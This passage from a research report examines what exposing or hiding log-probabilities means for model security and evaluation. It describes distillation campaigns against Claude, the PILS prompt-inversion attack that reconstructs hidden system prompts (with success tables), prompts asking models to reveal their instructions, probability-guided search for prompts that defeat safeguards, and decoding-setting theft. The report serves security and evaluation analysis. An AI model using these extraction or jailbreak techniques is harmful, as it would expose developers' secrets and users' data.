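| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Many of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request, and used the results to help train its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover reasoning that Anthropic had tried to withhold. A worked solution is valuable for training a student model because it shows the steps. The probabilities at each position add only detail about the alternatives the teacher model didn't choose.

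DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and Anthropic says this made Claude work as a reward model, which scores a student's answers during training. Such grades can partly substitute for the variant described above, in which the teacher assesses text it did not write. They are much less detailed than a probability for every token, but any chatbot can give them.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, calls quantity a crude measure and points to many cases where a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. Anthropic also has a stake, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls on chips. But in its own research, Anthropic found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning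 and tool use with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

The US government also treats distillation as a problem of text. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies recommend three immediate actions, none of which concerns logprobs: detecting suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies.

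According to its list of copied models, MiniMax distilled both Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned logprobs, and Gemini 3 Pro, which did not, so the loss of logprobs did not deter it. The list needs some caution, though, because it includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

The claim that hiding logprobs protects a model from distillation is therefore weak. Claude's logprobs were hidden from the start, yet it became the target of the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, makes a similar point about a stronger protection. It says companies have invested heavily in guarding their weights, but distillation gets around those defences because it needs only a model's responses.

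Logprobs might still have made the copying worse. Nobody can tell from these campaigns how many exchanges Alibaba would have needed if it had seen full distributions. A company that can send nearly 3 million requests a day, as Alibaba did at its peak, may not care much about needing fewer. But Anthropic finds distillers partly by their volume and repetition, so a method that needed a tenth of the requests would be harder to detect. This is the best argument for hiding logprobs from anonymous customers, but it is much weaker for an evaluator whom the developer has identified and whose queries it can count.

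Limiting the text seems to work better. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the safeguards as restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Anthropic had already made Claude summarise its reasoning, so that copied transcripts are less useful for training. The figure is the company's own and can't include distillers it hasn't noticed. Even so, a reduction of this size suggests that the reasoning text was what made Claude worth distilling.

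### Recovering hidden prompts

A company that builds a product on a language model usually places hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's input. These instructions may contain trade secrets or private data. They also influence every probability the model computes, so someone who sees the probabilities can try to reconstruct the prompt from them, a technique called prompt inversion.

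The 2025 method PILS, short for prompt inversion from logprob sequences, relies, like the attack on the last layer, on the fact that a short hidden vector determines all the logits. If $W_i$ is the row of the output projection matrix for token $i$, $W_r$ is the row for some reference token and $h$ is the hidden vector, then

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (W_i - W_r) \cdot h$$

The difference between any two logprobs is a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. If $h$ has $d$ entries, then $d$ linearly independent differences contain all the information in $h$.

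The four-token model has a hidden dimension of 2, so two gaps are enough. With "Perth" as the reference, the gap for "Canberra" is 3 and the gap for "Sydney" is 2. In this model the gap for "Melbourne" is always twice the "Sydney" gap minus the "Canberra" gap, here 1, so recording it would add no information. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same reasoning reduces the number of logprobs needed per position from 100,277 to about 4,600. An attacker can therefore record 21 positions with fewer logprobs than one complete distribution requires. In practice PILS records 100 more tokens than the hidden dimension and picks them at random, because some tokens have nearly redundant rows.

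PILS records these gaps at each step while the model writes its answer. It passes them to a second model, the inverter, which was trained on 2 million example prompts to reconstruct the original prompt from such sequences. The later steps matter because the model may not use part of the prompt until well into its answer. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear". It also recovered "felt" when the model wrote "have", which is a less obvious clue.

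The table shows how often each method recovered the exact prompt from the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The chat version was trained further to follow instructions. The text-only inverter uses the model's written output, and "asking" means using the best of several prompts that tell the model to reveal its instructions.

| Model and type of prompt | PILS | Best earlier logprob method | Text-only inverter | Asking |
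|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, general instructions | 51.1% | 23.4% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Chat, coding tasks | 60.5% | 8.2% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Chat, conversations | 13.0% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Base, general instructions | 51.2% | 26.6% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Base, coding tasks | 48.1% | 10.5% | – | 61.5% |
| Base, conversations | 35.4% | 6.3% | – | 64.5% |

For the chat model, logprobs more than double the rate of prompt recovery on general instructions and more than triple it on coding tasks. The improvement depends on using probabilities from many steps. With only the first step, PILS recovered 24.3% of the general instructions, barely more than the text-only inverter, and 3.2% of the coding prompts, far fewer. An interface that returned one distribution at the start of each answer would therefore reveal little more about the prompt than the text alone. The base model tends to repeat its prompt word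 for word, so asking for the prompt works better than PILS on two of the three sets.

System prompts are the main reason to want such a method, but they are much harder to recover. On two collections of system prompts for Llama 2 Chat, PILS scored 38.3 and 34.1 on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100, compared with 88.9 on general instructions. The text-only inverter scored 25.3 and 32.2, so the logprobs added almost nothing on the second collection. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised PILS's scores to 50.7 and 43.7, which is enough to reveal the subject of a system prompt and some of its wording.

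PILS also adapts poorly to models it wasn't trained on. When the researchers applied an inverter trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B Instruct, it scored 37.7 on general instructions, while the text-only inverter scored 61.0. An attacker would therefore want to train a new inverter for each target, which is easy with an open model but very expensive with a commercial one. Two million prompts with 16 steps each make 32 million distributions. At 800 queries per distribution, Finlayson and colleagues' estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo, the attacker would need about 26 billion queries, some 170 times the number of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude. A smaller training set might be enough, but the high recovery rates all come from open models, which the researchers could run themselves without paying for queries.

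The researchers warn companies not to rely on cost alone to keep prompts secret, and add that removing logit bias would block their attack. Text-only inversion would still be possible, so a company that puts a password or a customer's data into a system prompt takes a risk whether or not its interface returns logprobs.

### Attack search and decoding settings

Some people use automated search to find prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Probabilities can guide such a search because they can change gradually while the text of the refusal stays the same. Evaluators who test safeguards run similar searches and benefit from the same information. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) lists this kind of attack, along with distillation and training-data extraction, among the things that ordinary API access already makes possible. Hiding probabilities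 may slow such a search, but the attacker can still see whether the model refuses.

The last and smallest of these risks is that someone could infer a product's decoding settings, such as the temperature, which control how it chooses tokens from a model's probabilities. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, inferred these settings by comparing the model's probabilities with the generated text. For example, the four-token model gives "Canberra" 2.72 times the probability of "Sydney". If a product built on that model writes "Canberra" 7.39 times as often as "Sydney", the logarithm of the ratio has doubled from 1 to 2, so the product must use a temperature of 0.5. The attack needs the probabilities of only the top two tokens, and it cost between $0.80 and $40 for four versions of GPT-3. Naseh and colleagues tested it on settings they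 had chosen themselves, not on a real product. The newest Claude models no longer have an adjustable temperature to infer, since Anthropic rejects any value below 1 and treats anything higher as 1.

### Which risks depend most on logprobs?

Recovering decoding settings depends most on logprobs because it starts from the model's own probabilities, but few companies would lose much if theirs were recovered. Prompt inversion comes next, since logprobs can double or triple the share of prompts that an attacker recovers from an open chat model. They help less with system prompts, though, and the method is hardly practical against a commercial model. Attack search is harder to rank, but it probably belongs below prompt inversion because it can continue without logprobs, though less efficiently.

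Of the four attacks, distillation depends least on logprobs, although a student model learns more from a full distribution than from a single token. It is also the only one that companies are known to have carried out against commercial models on an industrial scale, and they did it to Claude using only text. Hiding logprobs protects the weights of the last layer more than it protects the abilities that competitors have been copying.

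## What have developers withdrawn since 2023, and why?

OpenAI and Google have both cut back the logprobs they return to customers, usually without explaining why. Anthropic never returned any. The only change with a well-documented reason came in March 2024, when OpenAI altered logit bias because of the extraction attack. Later changes removed much more, and outsiders have to infer the reasons from the timing and details of those changes.

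### OpenAI

Text scoring was the first feature withdrawn. In 2023 OpenAI emailed customers that it was ending the combination of "echo" and "logprobs", which had let them see the probabilities a model assigned to text they supplied. Customers complained about the short notice and could only guess at the reason. Some suspected that OpenAI ended scoring because it revealed too much about training, since anyone could paste in a passage from a copyrighted book and see how confidently the model predicted it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its most capable models, lists the older interface, which had offered scoring, as unsupported.

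OpenAI next changed how logit bias worked. Users in a thread on its developer forum, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, reported that from about 4 March 2024 a bias no longer affected the returned logprobs. OpenAI emailed some customers, but others found out when their programs failed. One researcher, who was studying how well a model could guess an author's sex and other traits from an essay, had used logit bias to get probabilities for answers outside the top-k list. After the change, the researcher had to use the list alone. It nearly always contained the answers the study needed, but it would not have been enough for a study of rarer answers.

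At about the same time, OpenAI raised the number of alternatives it returned from 5 to 20. While logit bias still affected the list, this increase would have let an attacker learn 19 new logits per query instead of 4. Once the bias no longer affected it, the list showed the same 20 tokens however often the attacker asked, so OpenAI could lengthen it without reopening the leak. The changes gave ordinary users a longer list and disadvantaged only those who needed the probability of an unlikely token.

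OpenAI next withheld logprobs from all users of its reasoning models, starting with o1-preview. Users can't see these models' reasoning text either. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer describes using logprobs to judge how far to trust a model's answers about a set of documents, and having to drop the check when moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. Another user points out that gpt-5-chat, a variant that doesn't reason, also returned no logprobs.

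OpenAI restored logprobs with GPT-5.1 without announcing it, but only for requests that turn reasoning off. Sources disagree on how many alternatives the later models return. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives a maximum of 5 for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer could request up to 5 alternatives from GPT-5.1, but requests for more than one from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 failed. Another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed.

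These failures look more like a bug than a policy. OpenAI has specific messages for requests it doesn't allow, such as "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but the developers received a general server error with advice to try again. A tester could also miss the problem, because the interface reported success but returned no logprobs if a request set the number of alternatives and left out a second setting.

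### Google

Google has granted and withdrawn access to logprobs several times. Access has often differed between its two main interfaces, the Gemini API for developers in general and Vertex AI, which is part of its cloud platform for businesses. In an early forum thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, one developer reported reaching a daily limit on requests with logprobs after three calls. Another reported that several Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models rejected such requests.

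Google officially introduced logprobs on Vertex AI on 16 July 2025. Dong (2025) promoted the feature on Google's developer blog in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, claiming that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Three months later, the Gemini API stopped returning logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Flash overnight. Developers in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* looked for an announcement and found none. One discovered that Vertex AI still returned logprobs for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

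Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro also returned logprobs through Vertex AI at first, while Google still labelled the models previews. According to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, both stopped doing so on the same day, some time between the release of 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and the end of April. A tester's result would therefore have depended on the month and the interface, which may explain why *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* dates Google's withdrawal to Gemini 3.1 Pro in its main text but to Gemini 3.0 Pro in its appendix.

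In the summer of 2026, a developer asked Google whether the lack of logprobs in its newest Gemini models was a fault or a decision, in J_Kvt's thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that the interface was working as intended and that Google no longer returned logprobs for "3.X models", but gave no reason. Google's public changelog for the Gemini API doesn't mention logprobs in its entries from December 2025 to October 2026, though they cover changes as small as the renaming of one field (Google, 2026).

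The older models that returned logprobs are now becoming unavailable. In September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, and said it would keep the models running until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Google's notices, the Gemini API has since 1 December sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite. A researcher repeating an old experiment on either model through the Gemini API will therefore get answers from a different model. The notices don't cover Vertex AI.

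### What current models return

The table's entries for GPT-4o through GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 and 3, and Claude are based mainly on *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, published in September 2026. The entries for GPT-6 and Gemini 4 are based on the companies' documentation. Those for Grok and the hosting companies come from tests that Chauvin and colleagues ran in 2025, so they may be out of date.

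| Model | Release | Logprobs | Most alternatives per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Only with reasoning off | 5; one developer got 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Only with reasoning off | 5; developers got 1 or 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 2026 | No | – |
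| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | 2026 | Only with reasoning off | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 | 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes, on Vertex AI | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | November 2025, February 2026 | No, though the previews did | – |
| Gemini 4 | October and November 2026 | Unclear, probably not | – |
| Claude, all versions | – | Never | – |
| Grok | Tests in 2025 | Yes | 8 |
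| Open-weight models on commercial hosts | Tests in 2025 | Depends on the host | 5 to 20 |
| Open-weight models on the tester's own hardware | – | Yes | All tokens |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from every request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra's five effort levels run from "low" to "max" and don't include "none", so developers have no supported way to get logprobs from it. The same is true of GPT-6.1 Sol. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do have the "none" setting, as does the older GPT-6 Sol, but a tester who uses it measures the model without the reasoning that makes it most capable. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2, but if that model also lacks the "none" setting, the rule would rule out logprobs for it too.

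Google's documentation doesn't settle whether Gemini 4 returns logprobs. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* still describes a setting that returns up to 20 alternatives, and lists no exceptions. This is weak evidence that the setting works on Gemini 4, because the page lists no exception for Gemini 3 either, and Google has confirmed that the setting doesn't work there. Google Cloud's migration guide doesn't include logprobs among the settings that developers must remove when they move to Gemini 4. However, the Japanese version of Google's guide to generation settings, Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, introduces a group of settings that return details about tokens or control how much answers vary, and then describes only the random seed. The introduction is probably left over from a deleted section on logprobs. Together with Google's reply about the 3.X models, this makes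 it likely that Gemini 4 returns none, but a single request to each model would be better evidence than any of these pages.

Chauvin and colleagues tested which endpoints on OpenRouter return logprobs. OpenRouter listed 813 endpoints, each offering a particular model from a particular provider. The team sent each one the letter "x", requested a single token, and got a correct response from 710. Many of the others failed only because of rate limits. The team then repeated the request with logprobs turned on, and 164 of the 710 endpoints (23%) returned them. The hosting company Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure returned 5 logprobs per position, xAI returned 8 for its Grok models, and the rest returned 20.

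The number of alternatives returned depends partly on the host. In the same survey, Azure returned 5 for GPT-4o and OpenAI returned 20. A gateway can also impose its own limits. In September 2025, OpenRouter began rejecting requests to GPT-4.1 models for fewer than 16 tokens, while OpenAI's own interface still accepted them. The survey's one-token request could therefore miss endpoints that return logprobs for longer answers, so the true share may be somewhat above 23%. That figure also counts every endpoint equally, whether it serves a leading model or an obscure one.

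None of these limits apply to people who run an open-weight model themselves, since they can read every logit. OpenAI and Google, two of the companies that have restricted their commercial interfaces, have released open-weight models (gpt-oss and Gemma). Testers can use these models to develop a method that needs probabilities, but they can't then apply it to GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

### Documented and inferred reasons

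The extraction attack explains the March 2024 change to logit bias, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a response to their work. It explains the later rule on reasoning models much less well. GPT-5.2 still provides logprobs when reasoning is turned off, and presumably the same last layer computes the logits in both modes. A company that mainly wanted to protect that layer would have no reason to treat the two modes differently.

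Google has come closest to explaining its decisions in a reply about its Interactions API, a newer interface launched in December 2025 without logprobs. When a developer asked about the omission in LossFunctionary's thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google replied that it had "streamlined" the interface by removing alternative candidates, so that developers would get the model's top output as the single best answer. This explains the design of one interface, but not why Google turned off a working feature in another.

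Still, developers may have withdrawn logprobs partly to simplify their interfaces. Google and OpenAI both seem to be moving away from interfaces that expose how a model picks its tokens. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature and two related settings, and Google Cloud says that its newer models manage their own sampling. OpenAI's instruction to API users to remove logprobs also covers temperature. Temperature and its related settings don't leak weights, so protecting weights wouldn't explain their removal.

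Hidden reasoning is probably the better explanation for OpenAI's withdrawal of logprobs. Logprobs for the hidden text would reveal much of it, since the most likely token at each position is often the one the model wrote. OpenAI could return logprobs for only the visible answer, but those also depend on the hidden reasoning. They might therefore help someone reconstruct it, much as prompt inversion reconstructs a system prompt.

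The answer's logprobs also mean less after reasoning. If $r$ stands for a possible chain of reasoning, the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

An interface would return only the probability of the answer given the one chain of reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to "Canberra" nine times in ten and to "Sydney" once, and the model assigns its final answer a probability close to 1 each time. A user who took that probability as the model's overall confidence would be misled, especially when the answer was "Sydney". OpenAI may have chosen to return no probabilities for this reason.

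Hidden reasoning is probably not the only reason developers withdrew logprobs. The gpt-5-chat variant did not reason and still returned no logprobs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers but returned them on Vertex AI. Reasoning models can therefore return logprobs, so withholding them is a choice rather than a technical necessity.

Preventing distillation is a plausible motive for both companies, but neither has stated it, and the large distillation campaigns against Claude needed only text. OpenAI's rule would at least keep distillers from combining probabilities with the model's best answers, which come from reasoning.

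The cost of serving logprobs can't explain much. Finlayson and colleagues' point about bandwidth applied to full distributions, which are far larger than a list of 20 numbers. Google's early daily limit on logprob requests suggests that they once strained its capacity, though the limit could equally have been a precaution against abuse. Maintaining a rarely used feature may cost more than sending the numbers, and the unexplained server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 suggest that OpenAI gave the feature little attention.

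It is hard to judge from outside whether few customers wanted logprobs, because neither company has published usage figures and the people who complain on forums are those who used the feature. But Google seems to think that customers want reliable measures of confidence. In November 2026, according to Releasebot, it launched the Decisions API, which uses a dedicated model to make "calibrated" choices between given options. The API may serve a business that used logprobs to sort documents, but it doesn't show how confident Gemini 4 is, because the answers come from a different model.

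## What do capability and calibration tests lose without probabilities?

Without log-probabilities, a tester can still ask a model questions and grade its written answers. The loss depends mostly on how long those answers are. Probabilities make short-answer tests cheaper to run and more precise, and a few kinds of test can't run without them, but they add little when a model reasons at length before answering.

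### Scoring answers the model did not write

Written answers are hard to mark because a model can word a correct answer in many ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* points out that the best tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. In likelihood-based scoring, the tester appends each possible answer to the question, uses text scoring to get its probability, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' logprobs.

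Every extra token lowers this sum, which penalizes long answers. Suppose a wrong answer has two tokens with logprobs of −1.5 each, and the right answer has five tokens with logprobs of −0.8 each. The totals are −3.0 and −4.0, so the wrong answer scores higher. Dividing each total by its number of tokens gives −1.5 and −0.8, so the right answer scores higher. Some testers divide by the length in bytes instead, because models split text into tokens differently. Others subtract the answer's logprob when the question is left out, so that a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

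A simpler version needs only top-k output. The prompt lists the options with letters, and the tester compares the probabilities of the letters. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a test of what models know about Arabic and Islamic culture, works this way. The letters are usually among the most likely next tokens, so a list of the top 20 tokens will normally include them.

The two versions can give very different results. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, the open model Falcon-7B scored 40.2% on a set of science questions when the testers compared the text of the answers, but 25.9% when they compared letters, which is about what guessing among four options would score. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4%. A tester who can use only letters will therefore underrate some weak models. For strong models, letters may well be the better choice. *In Case You Missed It*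 (2024) argues that people taking an exam also see all the options together, and that some questions can hardly be answered without them.

The loss is greater for comparisons between open and closed models. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, scores open-weight models by the probability they assign to each answer, but scores closed models by the text they write because their probabilities are not available. Part of any gap between the two groups could therefore come from the scoring method. Scoring by probability also prevents a model from reasoning before it answers, while a model that writes its answer can work through the problem first unless the tester forbids it.

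### Comparing two sentences

Linguists use the probabilities of supplied text in minimal-pair tests, which compare two sentences that differ in one feature. A model that has learned English agreement should assign a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". BLiMP, a standard collection, contains 67,000 such pairs.

The two sentences must match closely because a sentence's probability depends on how likely its message is as well as on whether it is grammatical, as *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains. A grammatical sentence about something odd can be less probable than an ungrammatical one about something ordinary. If both sentences carry the same message, the difference between their probabilities mostly reflects grammar.

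Without probabilities, evaluators can ask the model which sentence is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. Reading the probabilities generally worked as well as asking, or better. The answers also agreed less with the probabilities as the question moved further from next-word prediction. A model may have learned a rule that it can't report when asked, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the rule. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because they returned no token probabilities at the time.

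Larger models have narrowed this gap. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) confirms that asking works only with sufficiently large models, but finds that with those models it can be more reliable than probabilities for sentences unlike the model's usual style. It also cites a 2025 study in which large models did slightly better when asked. Losing minimal-pair tests for today's leading models probably matters more to linguists, who want to know what a model has learned from text, than to someone who wants to know whether it can write good English.

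Some related tests need less access. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* has models rate statements on a scale and reads the probability of every point, which shows both the model's preferred rating and how uncertain it is. A nine-point scale can fit in a list of 20 tokens but not in a list of five. But perplexity, an older measure of how well a model predicts a body of text, needs text scoring for the whole text. It is the exponential of the average negative logprob per token, so a passage whose tokens all have a probability of 0.032 has a perplexity of about 31.

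| Test | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, comparing letters | Top-k output |
| Multiple choice, comparing the text of the answers | Text scoring |
| Minimal pair that differs only in the last word | Top-k output, if both words are on the list |
| Minimal pair of whole sentences | Text scoring |
| Rating on a scale | Top-k output, if every point is on the list |
| Perplexity | Text scoring |
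| Marking written answers | Text only |

### How many samples does one probability replace?

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.7. A tester who sees only text has to estimate this number by asking the question repeatedly. After $n$ attempts, the standard error, which is the typical size of the mistake in the estimate, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{n}}$$

Suppose a model has a 0.7 probability of answering a question correctly. A tester who estimates this from 100 samples could easily count 65 or 75 correct answers, because the standard error is about 0.046. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,100 samples. If the answer is a single token, one request for its logprob returns −0.357, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7. This value has no sampling error, only small variation between identical requests.

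Most testers care about the score on a whole test, where the saving is smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of an average score over $n$ questions into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

Here $x$ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, which varies because some questions are harder than others. This variation adds uncertainty because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. The second term is the noise from drawing one answer per question, and using probabilities removes only this term.

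In Miller's example, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first term is then 1/12 and the second is 1/6, so using probabilities removes two-thirds of the variance. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error falls from 1.6 percentage points to 0.9, the same improvement as tripling the number of questions. A tester without probabilities can get much of this benefit by asking each question several times. Using $K$ answers per question reduces the variance to $(1 + 2/K)/3$ of its single-answer value. Ten answers per question give a standard error of 1.0 point, nearly as low as with probabilities, but the test costs ten times as much. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* notes that such costs fall mainly on independent researchers.

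Setting the temperature to 0 removes the sampling noise but doesn't solve the problem. The model then gets each question either always right or always wrong, so a 0.6 chance of a correct answer becomes 1 and a 0.4 chance becomes 0. In the same example, the first term rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which cancels the gain. Miller also warns that the change can bias the score.

Sampling noise matters more when a tester compares two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty but leaves the sampling noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, two models that solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem reduces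 this to 8 points. If the tester also averages over many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are enough.

Probabilities can't replace the averaging on HumanEval, because many different programs solve the same problem, and a tester would have to find all of them and add up their probabilities. Miller limits the method to tests in which the model answers without reasoning first. Charnock and colleagues cite Miller's paper when they argue that access to logits and logprobs gives more accurate estimates of dangerous capabilities. That is right for multiple-choice questions about, say, virology, but not for tests in which an agent works for hours on a computer, where the evaluator needs more runs and more time.

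### Measuring calibration

A probability of 0.7 for "Canberra" means that the model will write "Canberra" in 70% of samples, not that the answer has a 70% chance of being right. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right over many questions, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, in which $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$:

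$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Take an invented model that has answered 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.080 |

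The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.12. The model is overconfident in every bin, and most of the error comes from answers with confidence near 100%.

A low ECE alone doesn't make a model's confidence useful. The invented model got 72 of the 100 questions right. If it had reported 72% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Testers therefore often also report AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores separate the two. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

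Testers can estimate the confidence used in these calculations without logprobs, by asking the model to state a percentage or by sampling many answers and counting how often they agree. The better of these substitutes can be good enough, partly because the token probabilities of finished models are often poorly calibrated.

### Why training spoils token probabilities

A model is first trained to predict ordinary text, which rewards accurate probabilities. If 70% of the texts with a certain opening continue with the same word, the model does best by giving that word a probability of 0.7. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes models at this stage as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

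Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with 30%. A model that gives them in those proportions is right 58% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$), while one that always gives the first is right 70%. Training for correct answers therefore pushes the model's probability for the first answer towards 1, although that answer's chance of being right is still 70%.

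Other parts of the process add to this overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during training, give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Models trained for conversation are also more confident in an answer when the chat format presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's.

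The damage to calibration varies with the training method and the test. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found calibration errors above 0.3 on mathematics problems in every base model it tested, and reinforcement learning made the overconfidence worse. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions evidently doesn't carry over to longer problems. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, but left the models much worse calibrated.

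Reasoning causes a separate problem, because the final answer's probability depends on the chain of reasoning the model happened to write. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* sampled many chains of reasoning, checked how often the final token's probability exceeded 0.99, and found too little variety in confidence for reinforcement learning to use.

Because these values are so extreme, using the final token's probability barely reduces variance. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 70% of its runs, and the right answer's final probability is always either 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the reasoning. A tester needs about 2,000 runs for a standard error of 0.01 when averaging these probabilities, compared with 2,100 when counting right answers from the text alone.

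Hidden logprobs are therefore a small loss for someone who only needs a usable confidence score from a reasoning model, but a real loss for someone studying how training has distorted the model's probabilities, because asking the model for its confidence can't show that distortion directly.

### The case that little is lost

The best evidence for stated confidence as a substitute for logprobs comes from models that judge other models' work. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yu-Chung Hsiao of Cisco compared stated confidence with G-Eval, which uses logprobs. In G-Eval, the judge gives a rating from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the score is 4.4. In the stated-confidence method, the judge writes "True" or "False" and a confidence from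 0 to 100. In the full version, Hsiao also warns the judge that it has been overconfident in the past and has it argue both sides before deciding.

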